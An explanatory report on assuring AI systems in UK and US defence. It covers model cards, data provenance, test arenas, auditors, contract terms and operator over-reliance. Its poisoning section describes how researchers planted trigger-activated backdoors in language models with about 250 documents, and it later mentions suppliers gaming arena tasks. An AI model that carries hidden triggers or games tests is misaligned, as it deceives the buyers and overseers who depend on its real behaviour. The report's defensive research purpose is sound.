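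GCHQ's *What is Bailo?* lists consistent compliance and review among the tool's aims, along with monitoring models in operation. According to GCHQ's *Model Card Lifecycle Review*, model owners should also check their cards periodically. A shared store is especially useful after something goes wrong. If the army discovers a fault in one batch of photographs, and the cards record which models used that batch, it can find all the affected models in an afternoon. But reviewers mostly see what someone has written on the card. If a supplier falsely claims to have snow photographs, the claim may pass both reviews unless a reviewer asks to see the photographs.

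Karner, Knack and colleagues (2026) report in *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security* that national security bodies do most of their assurance in-house and buy outside tools only for specialised tasks. One official found the documentation process "incredibly helpful" in such a heavily regulated setting. The wider defence sector started later. CSIS reports that the Defence AI Centre's model card is now in use across UK defence, with a risk assessment process and guidance on what assessors should ask. The card and guidance resemble those Powell and Oswald wanted, although JSP 936, the MOD's AI directive, was also pushing defence in that direction. No national security body seems to have published a completed six-part card for a real system. Standard contract terms, which Powell and Oswald also recommended, were still missing in 2026.

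### Poisoned training data

A supplier can fill in every part of the card honestly and still sell a compromised model. In data poisoning, an attacker tampers with the training data, often to plant a backdoor that responds only to a hidden trigger.

Researchers used to assume that to poison a model, an attacker had to control a fixed share of its training data, such as 0.1%. This made large models seem safer, because 0.1% of their training text is an enormous amount to plant. In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute tested the assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained language models of four sizes from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the numbers that a model adjusts as it learns). Each model got about 20 tokens of text per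 parameter, so the larger models got proportionally more text. A token is a word or part of one.

The team mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each model's training text. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of an ordinary document, followed by a trigger phrase and 400 to 900 random tokens. A model that learned from these would write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. The team also varied the amount of clean text for the two smallest model sizes and trained every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

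They then gave the models 300 ordinary passages, with and without the trigger, and measured perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable. An increase of 50 means noticeably worse text. One hundred documents did not reliably create a backdoor, but with 250, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size. Those 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. The largest model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but the extra text did not protect it.

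The team found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the later stage in which developers adapt a finished model. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed. The number of poisoned examples largely determined whether the attack worked, even when the team increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000. The poisoned model did about as well as an unpoisoned one on standard capability tests, so a buyer who runs only those tests could easily miss the backdoor.

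The experiment has important limits. Today's leading models are probably far larger than 13 billion parameters, and gibberish is easy to teach. The team didn't check whether the backdoors in their newly trained models would survive the safety training that companies add before release. In a related experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor. Anthropic also says that an attacker's main difficulty is getting any documents into the training data at all, and that defenders have some advantage because they can inspect the data after the attacker has acted. The result shows that size alone does not protect a model, but it is not evidence that anyone has poisoned a model now in military use.

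The experiment also doesn't show how many photographs it would take to poison the vehicle finder, because it used text. But suppose an enemy agent at the labelling firm leaves the box off every truck with a cross of white tape on its roof. If none of the 2,000 trucks in the winter flights has tape on it, the tool still scores 96%. The enemy can then tape its trucks when it needs to hide them.

### What provenance records can catch

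A provenance record lists where each piece of data came from and who handled it. If the army learns that the labelling firm employed an enemy agent, it can use the record to find which photographs the agent labelled and which versions of the tool were trained on them. If the record includes a digital fingerprint of each file, the army can also detect changes made after the fingerprint was taken.

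A provenance record won't show that a file was bad from the start. If the agent leaves off the boxes before anyone takes the fingerprints, every entry will be accurate and every fingerprint will match. The same goes for a public web page that an attacker edits before a model developer copies it. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the text on Wikipedia, which would look like a reputable source in any provenance record.

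Somebody therefore has to inspect the data too, and whether that is practical depends on the amount of data. Suppose the company used 5,000 photographs and the agent spoiled 250 of them. If the army relabelled 100 at random, it would have a better than 99% chance of finding at least one missing box. Now suppose a developer trained a language model on 260 million documents, 250 of them poisoned. A reviewer who read 10,000 at random would have about a 1% chance of seeing a poisoned one.

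Many small companies start from a large model that someone else trained on internet material, then adapt it with their own data. The army would learn nothing about that earlier stage by relabelling 100 photographs. It would have to find out which model the company started from, test for triggers, and limit the damage a triggered failure could do, for instance by having analysts search some of the video without the tool. Even filtering the training data may not be enough, because Souly and colleagues mention a method that teaches a model a response to a prompt that never appears in that data.

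### The AI Model Arena

A claim about how well the tool finds trucks is much easier to check, because the army can test it without seeing the training data. The MOD built the AI Model Arena for such tests with Advai, the small company that specialises in breaking AI systems, and a government investment fund. The Defence AI Centre's *Launching the AI Model Arena* describes a pilot platform on which suppliers test their models against defence tasks, an approach it calls "demonstration by doing". According to Government Transformation's *MoD launches AI Model Arena to speed up defence procurement*, the platform can test up to 100 models at once and assess their performance, reliability, robustness and security.

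One of its competitions seems well suited to the vehicle finder. The Ministry of Defence's *DDAITF/008 Computer Vision Capability* invites suppliers whose models can find military objects in images, and offers to help them improve with representative data and feedback from live exercises. The procurement site Stotles lists the contract at £2.5 million and the closing date as 15 September 2026. A small company with a good model and no contacts in the ministry would probably do better in this competition than in one that rewards well-written proposals.

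However, a supplier that enters repeatedly can learn to do well on the arena's tasks without getting better at the real job, so the ministry would need to keep some of its footage hidden from suppliers. The arena would also miss the white tape unless a tester thought to try it. Karner and colleagues note that this kind of contest is hard to apply to AI built into a larger platform, such as a drone that also steers by what it sees. CSIS describes the arena as still a pilot, with no permanent funding and no set process for using its results to monitor systems in service. It recommends using the results as the baseline for that monitoring. For example, if the vehicle finder scored 96% in the arena but 90% in its second month of use, someone would then have to investigate the drop.

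### Auditors for the model makers

A buyer can also have outsiders test a system. British police asked the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, for an independent check on the accuracy and bias of live facial recognition, and the laboratory brought in a private company for part of the work. In the best arrangement described to Karner and colleagues, the government sets the criteria, which means that nobody who profits from a pass chooses the pass mark. Suppliers and outside firms then test against those criteria, and the government validates the result.

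In the United States, the companies that make the largest models are about to hire auditors themselves. An accord with President Trump dated 29 September 2026 covers Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes it as self-regulation built on independent audits and internal controls. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, reports that at a meeting on 3 December each company agreed that by the end of the year it would set up an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and hire an outside auditor to do the same. The accord is voluntary and has no penalty for missing the deadline. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, adds that standards for controls and reviews by company boards are due in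 January.

These auditors could help an army that relies on a general-purpose model, because they would work inside a company where the army can see very little. But a company can meet the December deadline by signing a contract, and any findings will come later. The value of those findings will depend on what the auditors may examine, whether military customers can read the reports, and who pays. An auditor who hopes to be rehired has a reason to be lenient. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for such audits, includes an appendix on the risks of letting the audited company pay and on the alternatives. The army would still have to test how accurately the model summarises intercepted messages, because an audit of its general safety wouldn't establish that.

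### Why the market for outside assurance stays small

Karner and colleagues asked why defence and security bodies want third-party assurance, and why they don't buy more of it. They reviewed public documents and interviewed 15 people from government and industry between August and October 2025. Interviewees often lacked the staff, money or facilities to do the assurance themselves. Some thought it cheaper to hire an outside firm than to build a test centre, at least at first. They also wanted independence, because they thought suppliers couldn't be impartial about their own products. Buyers could also learn from seeing several firms' methods.

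The supply of AI assurance services is growing. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* counts over 524 companies in the British AI assurance market and values it at £1.01 billion in 2024. It says the market could reach £18.8 billion by 2035, but only if the country removes barriers to adopting AI. These figures cover the whole economy. Defence and security buyers face extra obstacles.

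A buyer who can't judge an AI system often can't judge an assurer either. There is no established certificate for AI assurers. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026), which tried out an assurance method and interviewed experts about it, also found that current standards are inconsistent and largely private. Interviewees used "assurance" for anything from a narrow technical test to a full review of law and ethics. Some buyers see assurance as box-ticking, while others assume that anything the government has bought must already have gone through it. If the army assumes the prime contractor has had the vehicle finder checked, and the prime contractor assumes the integrator has, it's possible that nobody has checked it.

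Assurers often can't see the training data or find out what the system is for. Partnership on AI's *Demand and Incentives for External AI Assurance* describes similar access problems outside defence. Official guidance may also call for "safety" without specifying a minimum. Short contracts give a firm little reason to build a specialised test that only one customer will buy. Some of the work requires security clearance, which further limits who can do it. One interviewee from policing said that forces tend to return to the same handful of vetted companies. Some officials also distrust outsiders altogether, and one objected to any process that happened wholly "outside of Crown control".

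With so few interviews, the study can identify obstacles but can't show how common each one is. Some interviewees work in the industry, and the project's stated purpose was to help the market grow, so the study may slightly overstate the case for buying more assurance. It also doesn't compare systems with and without outside assurance. Still, buyers and sellers described much the same problem, which makes the account more believable.

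Karner and colleagues suggest trying outside assurers on low-risk systems first. The army could give three firms the same version of the vehicle finder, with a few planted faults, and see which firms found them. This would be a cheap way to choose an assurer before anything important depended on the choice.

### Contract terms that would let a buyer look

None of these checks will work if the supplier can refuse them. CSIS proposes a set of standard terms for the MOD's AI contracts.

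| Term | What the supplier would have to do | When the army might need it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Data rights | Grant stated rights over training data, weights, evaluation data, operational data and configuration files | Another firm has to retrain the tool for snow |
| Escrow | Leave the training data, weights and configuration files with a neutral third party | The company goes bankrupt |
| Continuity | Agree exit arrangements, a named successor, the MOD's right to step in, and minimum notice before withdrawing or changing the service | The company drops its defence work during a campaign |
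| Portability | Provide export tools and the documents needed to run the model elsewhere | The army changes its drone software |
| Disclosure | Name the underlying models, outside components and countries where the system runs, at the start and after any significant change | An underlying model turns out to fall under foreign export controls |
| Funded upkeep | Monitor, evaluate and retrain the model, with a protected budget | Misses rise when the enemy changes its camouflage |

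CSIS would apply the continuity, portability and disclosure terms only above a threshold, which it does not specify. It also wants contracts to state what triggers a decision to retrain and who makes that decision. Routine updates, such as retraining on new footage of the same terrain, would get faster approval, while a new kind of terrain would count as a major change. The notice period would also help if a supplier and the army had a dispute over the supplier's usage limits.

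Powell and Oswald suggest further contract terms that would let the buyer, or an independent firm acting for it, carry out audits and spot checks. The supplier would have to report faults, preserve a copy of the system as it was when any harm occurred, and disclose any other customers that might pose a security concern. The contract could also restrict what the supplier learns from the army's data. Otherwise, the supplier might use footage from the winter front to improve a product it sells to someone else.

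The army may have a right to the files in escrow but be unable to use them, because they are incomplete or need an engineer who has left the company. Soon after signing, the army could ask another firm to rebuild the vehicle finder from the deposit and run it on the forty winter flights. If the copy finds noticeably fewer trucks than the original, something is missing from the deposit. The terms also have to apply to every company in the supply chain, because a prime contractor can't hand over photographs that it never had a right to see.

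The largest AI companies may refuse, because they have many other customers and their weights are among their most valuable property. Powell and Oswald acknowledge that suppliers often have considerable bargaining power. The army will probably get escrow from the small company that makes the vehicle finder, but it is less likely to get it from the maker of a leading language model. There, it may have to settle for a fixed copy of the model that it runs itself, its own tests and an auditor's report.

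### Trade secrets and small firms

Suppliers have a reasonable objection to all this. A carefully assembled set of photographs may be most of what a small company owns, and a prime contractor that sees it may no longer need the company. Powell and Oswald found that suppliers held back information for this reason, and CSIS accepts that the MOD's existing rules on intellectual property can hurt smaller firms that depend on protecting it.

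This is a strong argument against giving the photographs to everyone in the chain, but a weaker one against letting somebody check them. Powell and Oswald propose that suppliers let auditors inspect their intellectual property in a protected setting. The auditors would sign a confidentiality agreement and report only what the army needs to know. A supplier could also warrant in its contract that its data is sound, but Powell and Oswald doubt that this is enough for national security. The army could sue the company only after poisoned photographs had made the tool fail.

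Assurance is harder for small firms to afford. A large contractor can spread the cost of a compliance team over hundreds of contracts, while a company of twelve may have to take two engineers off the product. If the army asks every bidder for everything on the system card, it may be left with the firms that handle paperwork best. The MOD's ten largest suppliers already receive 39% of its procurement budget, according to CSIS, while much of Britain's AI talent works in smaller companies.

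The army can keep that cost down by asking for a shorter card where the risk is low, reusing evidence from earlier sales, and paying for some of the checking itself. CSIS proposes a separate purchasing route through which the MOD would hire accredited assurers independently of the system's supplier. This would spare the small company the bill and give the assurer less reason to please the company.

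For the vehicle finder, the army might pay an assurer to spend a week at the company's office. The assurer would count the photographs by season, terrain and source, relabel 100 of them, and report only the totals and the number of labelling mistakes. The army would learn from the totals that none of the photographs shows snow, and the company would not have to hand them over.

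## Can human operators make up for an unreliable system?

An army may still want to use the vehicle finder this winter after learning that none of the supplier's photographs shows snow. The usual compromise is to keep a person in charge by having an analyst check each detection before anyone acts on it. JSP 936 requires human control, and American policy has required since 2012 that weapons allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". But *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) also quotes an American delegation's warning that an operator who approves strikes by "reflexively pressing a button" exercises little judgement, if any.

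An analyst at the screen can catch the tool's mistakes only if they have information the tool lacks and time to use it. For example, the analyst might know that the trucks on a certain road belong to a dairy.

### Relying too much and too little

Trust is calibrated when an analyst relies on the tool as much as it deserves in the case at hand. An analyst over-relies on the tool by accepting a wrong box (an error of commission) or by not searching a field because the tool drew no box there (an error of omission). Psychologists call this tendency automation bias. An analyst under-relies on the tool by overruling it when it is right. Habitually overruling it despite evidence that the tool is better is called algorithm aversion.

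Operators can also cause deaths by relying too little on a system. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner carrying 290 people. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

*Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) points out that researchers distinguish trust from reliance but measure both in much the same way, often by counting how many times people follow the advice. This count can mislead, because if the tool draws 100 boxes and 95 are right, an analyst who accepts 95 of them looks perfectly calibrated but may have accepted all five wrong boxes and rejected five right ones.

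### What an alarm is worth

Suppose the vehicle finder has to pick enemy trucks out of ordinary traffic. In one day the drone films 10,000 objects, of which 100 are targets. The tool classifies 95% of the targets and 95% of the other objects correctly, so it raises an alarm for 95 targets and for 495 of the 9,900 other objects. Only 16% of the 590 alarms are real. An analyst who approves every alarm because they have heard that the tool is "95% accurate" will pass on about five false alarms for each real one.

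The analyst can trust the absence of an alarm much more, because only five of the 9,410 objects the tool does not flag are targets.

The value of an alarm depends heavily on how common targets are, even if the tool's error rates never change:

| Targets among 10,000 objects | Alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 509 | 2% |
| 100 | 590 | 16% |
| 1,000 | 1,400 | 68% |
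| 5,000 | 5,000 | 95% |

If half the objects at the July demonstration were army trucks, the tool's alarms were nearly always right, and the analysts would have learned to trust them. Over a busy road, the alarms are mostly wrong. To rely on the tool properly, analysts need to know its error rate on targets, its error rate on everything else, and roughly how common targets are where the drone is flying that day. The last is hard to know, since the army is flying the drone partly to find out how many targets are there.

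Checking the alarms helps, but if the analyst judges 90% of both real and false alarms correctly, about 86 real ones and 50 false ones still get through. More than a third of what reaches the commander is therefore wrong. At a minute per alarm, the checking also takes nearly ten hours. These figures hold only if the false alarms are no harder than usual for a person to judge, but a tarpaulin over a hay trailer might fool both the tool and the analyst.

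### How people use AI advice in experiments

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries. After five practice rounds with feedback, each person classified ten aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of the wings and tail. Each aircraft was partly hidden, and they had seven or ten seconds to answer. In most rounds a supposed teammate, either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, then suggested an answer. The suggestion was right or wrong at random, and the person could switch to it or keep their first answer.

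People who knew least about AI switched their answers after AI advice about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with a middling background in AI and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn's explanation is that a little knowledge makes people overconfident about AI, while learning more teaches them its limits. That's plausible, but participants got an average of only 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, barely better than chance, so switching may have been sensible for many of them. The study also compared different people, so it doesn't show that taking a course on AI would change how often someone switches.

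Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university. In the easier rounds, where a careful look could settle the answer, the cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9% of the rounds with AI advice, compared with 9.0% for the civilians. About half of that advice was right, so the chance of switching when the advice was wrong was higher. Kahn and colleagues estimated this chance at about 8% for cadets and 18% for civilians, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores, and views and knowledge of AI.

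The cadets also switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested, while the civilians hardly reacted to that description. Relying more on a well-tested system is a good habit in an officer, but only if the description is true. In the experiment, the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right, and the same might be true of a supplier's claims about testing.

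The results probably overstate how often both groups rejected correct AI advice. The rate appears to be about 45% of rounds in each group, which would suggest that under-reliance is the bigger problem. But for the cadets, it is a share of 516 rounds, roughly the total number of easier rounds they played with AI advice. It therefore seems to include rounds in which the cadet already had the right answer and had no reason to switch.

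This is decent evidence that future officers can resist bad advice better than other young people, but weaker evidence that training is the reason, as Kahn and colleagues accept. The cadets were volunteers from one academy, they did far better in the practice rounds (77% against 52%), and they took the test three years after the civilians, when AI was much more familiar. The experiment also couldn't measure errors of omission, which matter most for a tool that misses trucks under trees.

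*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* reports a more worrying result. In two experiments, people made simulated decisions about whether to use lethal force, with advice from a robot. The advice was random, and it made them about 20% less accurate. Somewhat reassuringly, they were less willing to change their minds after identifying somebody as a civilian than after identifying an enemy.

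### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot, the US Army's air and missile defence system, is much older than today's AI, but its crews have long had the job that the army now gives the analyst. On 22 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, an RAF Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. It seemed to be heading straight for the crew, who sent the electronic challenge that friendly aircraft answer automatically and got no reply. With about a minute to decide, they fired and killed both airmen.

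*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that the American inquiry blamed the misidentification on the aircraft's failed transponder and found that the battery's crew had followed the rules. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the British board of inquiry, which agreed about the fault but found many other causes. The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, when they should have matched the threat from Iraq. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from America, so the crew had a poor picture of the airspace, and they lacked one set of codes for recognising friendly aircraft. Their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and had not focused on spotting false alarms. If they had waited, the computer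 would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed.

After this, commanders wanted a second look before any launch, so batteries kept their launchers on standby while the system stayed in automatic mode. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), by the US Army psychologist who led the Army's study of the crews' performance, describes how this safeguard failed less than two weeks later. Radar interference produced a false missile track, and the officer in charge ordered the launchers to "ready", meaning only to prepare. Because the system was still in automatic mode, making the launchers ready caused it to fire. The interceptor found no missile, locked on to a US Navy F/A-18 instead, and killed its pilot.

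The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US secretary of defense, still judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success because it had engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it defended. But the board found that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack rather than a sky full of friendly aircraft, and it wanted operators to have more control. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one. This is the base-rate problem again. If Patriot had mistaken just one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would have raised about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones. The board also blamed poor links between air defence systems and unreliable identification equipment, whose faults were known from exercises.

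Two of the 11 American Patriot engagements in the war hit friendly aircraft. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that operational tests had already revealed the misclassification problem, but the operators' training didn't cover it. The Army's inquiry called the system "too lethal" for crews "trained to such a limited standard". It's hard to blame the crews for trusting the system when they hadn't been taught how it failed.

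The Army had relied on Patriot too much. The Air Force then stopped Patriot units from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. According to Hawley, ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for units to get permission first, so the rule in effect removed Patriot from combat.

### What improves an operator's reliance

The Army's remedy was to train operators on failures. Patriot trainees now practise incidents like those of 2003 and learn to question the computer's classifications, though Hawley wrote in 2017 that total training time had not grown much. Some experimental evidence supports training analysts. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) reports a randomised experiment with 32 intelligence analysts and 2,544 judgements, in which training made analysts better at telling real images from AI-generated ones. But spotting a fake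 image is a different skill from knowing when to doubt a tool.

Operators also need to find out when they were wrong. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports that people who received the correct answers learned how much to rely on an AI adviser. In a second experiment without the answers, a good adviser and a bad one had the same influence by the end. On operations, the analyst usually doesn't get the answers either, because nobody checks what was under the trees. The army could mix recordings of its own hidden trucks into the analyst's work and tell the analyst the results at the end of each shift.

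The evidence on what an AI system should show its operators is mixed. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), people relied on an AI more appropriately when they could see how certain it was, or when it asked them questions about the decision. Written explanations made no significant difference. *Increasing transparency of computer-aided detection impairs decision-making in visual search* found that a more transparent detection aid led to more false alarms when the aid was right 33% or 66% of the time, but had no effect when it was right 83% of the time. Extra information may therefore do the most harm with the least reliable tools. The certainty a system displays also has to be correct, which it was not in the Air Force's missile-recognition experiment.

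A second source can help greatly if its mistakes are independent of the first's. Suppose a radar also classifies 95% of targets and 95% of other objects correctly, and the analyst passes on an alarm only if both systems agree. About 90 real alarms and 25 false ones remain, so 78% are real instead of 16%. If the radar also mistakes half of the tool's false alarms for targets, only about 26% of the remaining alarms are real. A second model trained on the same photographs would probably share many of the first one's mistakes. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), an experiment in which people made 50 predictions with advice from panels of AIs, warns that several advisers can pressure a person to conform.

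Richard and colleagues report that when people supervise vehicles or machines remotely, the time available is one of the best predictors of how well they take over, and often matters more than experience. The army can give operators more time by putting sensors further forward or by choosing tasks that can wait. A Patriot crew under real missile attack can't do either, which is why it needed automation.

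### Supervising agents

An AI agent makes all of this harder. The analyst can compare a box with the picture underneath it, but an officer who receives a plan from an agent may not know which sources it consulted or what it assumed thirty steps earlier. The agent's behaviour may also have changed since the officer trained with it, so what the officer learned about its weaknesses may no longer apply.

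Agents also give operators more to check. An officer who gets 20 recommendations an hour has three minutes for each, and one who gets 600 has six seconds. The rate depends on the software and the tempo of the fighting, so the officer has the least time when the fighting is heaviest. Richard and colleagues add that more automation usually improves routine performance but leaves people less aware of the situation and slower to recover when the automation fails.

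An army can't tell from the approval rate whether the officer is still supervising the agent, because the rate rises both when the agent improves and when approval becomes a habit. Richard and colleagues want armies to record rejections and the reasons for them, but their review doesn't assess ways to test for the supervision problem it identifies. An army could run such a test by planting 40 bad recommendations in an exercise. If the officer approves 30 of them, approval offers very little protection.

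Tucker (2026) reports in *Will airmen trust AI?* that US Air Force leaders and operators will need new doctrine, training and permissions to become comfortable with agents. But comfort is a risky goal, because the Patriot crews were also comfortable with their system.

An army could instead have the officer set limits in advance and let the agent act within them. In Firlej and Taeihagh's terms, this shifts from direct control, where a person can override the machine, towards indirect control, which depends on how far people can trust the machine's performance. But the army kept a person in charge because it lacked good evidence about that performance. If the agent acts too fast for the person to check, the army is trusting the agent without that evidence. The army would do better to slow the agent down or give it only tasks whose results someone can undo.

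### People make mistakes too

A supporter of the tool can fairly object that this holds the machine to a standard nobody applies to people. In a US Air Force planning experiment in 2025, military staff took about 19 minutes to produce plans, and 48% of those plans were viable. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that the best AI tool took under a minute, and 97% of its plans were viable.

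The gap is too large to ignore, but the contest favoured the AI tools. According to Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026), the organisers deliberately gave stressed operators problems outside their normal training, and the company behind the best tool had carefully prepared the data for it. The colonel in charge said none of the tools was ready for operational use. In the previous experiment, AI-generated plans contained mistakes that took some expertise to notice. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* quotes a general's example of an infrared-guided weapon assigned to a target in cloudy weather.

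Comparing the 97% with the 48% also compares machines with people, but an army that keeps a person in charge needs to compare a team that has the tool with one that doesn't. The two comparisons can lead to different conclusions. *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* describes five experiments in which people judged whether two photographs showed the same face. With advice from a simulated algorithm that was more than 90.5% accurate, they did better than they had alone, but worse than the algorithm would have done alone. They overturned some of its correct decisions and missed some of its mistakes.

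Based on those results, the army would get more accurate answers by removing the person. That might be right for sorting photographs in an office, but it is much riskier at the front, where the tool's accuracy can collapse when it snows or the enemy changes its camouflage, and a person may be the only one who notices.

Automated tools sometimes fail to improve operators' performance. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* reports that automatic cues did not improve alert operators' detection of undersea threats, even though the operators used them sensibly. Tired operators also became more confident in their false alarms, so an army should test both tired and alert operators when it compares performance with and without a tool.

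The limited-use gate already compares analysts with and without the vehicle finder, but the army should count false alarms there as well as trucks found. Suppose analysts alone find 90 of 100 trucks and raise 20 false alarms, while analysts with the tool find 97 and raise 60. Using the tool is better for warning a convoy, because each false alarm delays the convoy by only a few minutes. If each alarm might lead to a strike, the army should probably stay with analysts alone.

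## Does assurance slow adoption or speed it?

Comparing analysts with and without the vehicle finder takes months, and a commander who wants the tool now may blame the comparison for the delay. Hegseth took a similar view in January 2026, when he listed test and evaluation among the blockers to remove. Others argue that assurance saves time, because people will not use a tool they don't trust. The Pentagon took this position in its 2022 plan for "Responsible AI", its name for making AI safe and trustworthy. According to GAO, the department expected trust to make people less hesitant and so speed up adoption.

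If assurance mainly slows adoption, we would expect projects that skip it to reach users sooner, and testing and approval to take up much of the time between a request and a working tool. If it mainly speeds adoption by building trust, we would expect people to avoid unassured tools, and good evidence to help a tool spread from unit to unit.

Assurance could delay a tool's delivery and still lead more people to keep using it. An army that skips winter trials of a vehicle-detection tool might have it in November instead of February, but half its analysts might give up on it by March because it misses trucks in the snow.

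### Do people wait for assurance?

GenAI.mil's growth is some evidence against the trust argument. According to ChatAI's *The Pentagon Turns to AI to Draft Congressional Reports*, the number of GenAI.mil users grew from 80,000 in December 2025 to 1.5 million in June 2026, out of a workforce of about 3.5 million. Over a million people therefore started using these tools while the Pentagon's responsible AI programme was short of staff and far from finished. But many of them were probably doing office work, where mistakes do little harm, and their superiors were urging them to use AI. Some may also have assumed that someone had already checked the tools.

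Trust may matter more when mistakes can kill people. The West Point cadets switched to an AI's answer nearly twice as often when researchers described the AI as extensively tested, and some British project teams felt more confident about proceeding once they had the MOD's directive. Neither result measures time saved, so the claim that assurance speeds up adoption is still mostly opinion.

An army could test the claim cheaply by giving the vehicle finder to eight similar units, giving four of them the trial results and a briefing on its weakness at finding vehicles under trees, and counting how many analysts in each group still use it after three months. More use wouldn't always be better, because if the trials had gone badly, the briefing should discourage analysts from using it.

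### The Pentagon's unfinished programme

GAO's October 2026 review examines whether the Pentagon did the work that was supposed to build trust. The 2022 plan contained 64 lines of effort, meant to produce the tools, processes and resources for applying the department's ethical principles at every stage of a system's life. One of the first to be completed required each component, such as a service or agency, to appoint someone to lead the other lines of effort. In April 2026, 29 of the 64 were still unfinished, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases*.

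The division that runs the programme is authorised to fill ten posts, including an AI ethicist. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) also reports that the division had filled three of them by February 2026. Officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the rest while the office was restructuring.

The components are supposed to solve shared problems through a working council, but it did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials blamed other priorities, including work on a generative AI toolkit. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) reports that officials from four components told GAO they ran into problems during this gap that collaboration would have helped to solve. The Joint Staff had trouble coordinating its work on the 2022 plan, and the Air Force struggled to get other components' practices while it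 built its own governance structure. The Air Force may well have spent time working out things that another service already knew.

GAO also asked ten components about one AI use case each. Seven said they would monitor the system's outputs after deployment, and three didn't know. Four had not identified any operational risks. The Marine Corps said the responsible AI tools were not available on classified systems, and the Air Force complained that suppliers' proprietary models were not transparent enough. GAO warns that ten use cases can't represent a department with at least 378. The survey closed in August 2025, so it can't show what Hegseth's strategy changed.

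GAO recommended that the Pentagon give the council a charter, with defined roles and a meeting schedule, and address the division's staffing needs. The Pentagon agreed to both recommendations by email. GAO's earlier recommendation that the department set a timeline for defining its AI workforce also remains open.

These findings show that the Pentagon neglected its own programme, but not whether the programme would have sped up adoption. GAO set out to examine implementation and oversight, not how long projects took. An office of three people and a council that didn't meet can hardly have been the main cause of delays in military AI, although the services' own testing might have been. A small office can still delay projects if teams have to wait for its advice.

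### Six and a half years against three months

In Britain, the argument about speed often starts from the average time procurement takes for projects worth more than £20 million. Chatham House's *I was part of the team behind the UK Strategic Defence Review* (2025) gives that average as 6.5 years. CSIS contrasts this with a three-month route for software and AI, which the MOD opened in April 2026. The route is one of three described in *March 2026 Desider* (2026), the magazine of the procurement organisation Defence Equipment & Support.

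| Route | What it covers | Previous average time to contract | Target |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Major modular platforms | Ships, aircraft, armoured vehicles | Six years | Two years |
| Modular upgrades | Sensors, weapons, communications | Three years | One year |
| Rapid commercial exploitation | Software, digital tools, uncrewed systems | Not given | Three-month cycles |

The 6.5-year figure is an average that includes warships, while the three-month figure is a target for things like software, so comparing them is misleading. Without a previous average for software, outsiders can't tell whether the MOD now buys AI faster, or by how much.

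The targets also cover only part of the wait. They measure the time from identifying a requirement to signing a contract, according to the UK Defence Journal. When an MP asked in October 2025 for the average time to delivery, the minister gave the average times to contract, according to Parallel Parliament's *Defence* (2025). The army could sign a contract for the vehicle finder in three months and still be waiting for delivery a year later.

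Much of the testing happens after the army signs a contract. Before then, it can compare rival products and assess their risks, but it can't fly forty winter tests with a finished tool until it has one. Tests of finished systems therefore probably explain little of the six years, and the new route doesn't shorten those tests. If the army signs in three months and then tests for nine, testing will look like the main obstacle, even if it takes no longer than before.

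Defence Equipment & Support gives some encouraging examples. Project ASGARD, an Army programme that uses AI to support decisions, delivered a working product for soldier training in three months. The Navy should get its first DragonFire laser weapon five years earlier than forecast. But the organisation chose these examples itself, and both projects began before the new routes opened. The UK Defence Journal quotes the minister as saying that over 300 purchases have used the ministry's new commercial pathways since March 2025, but he did not say how long they took.

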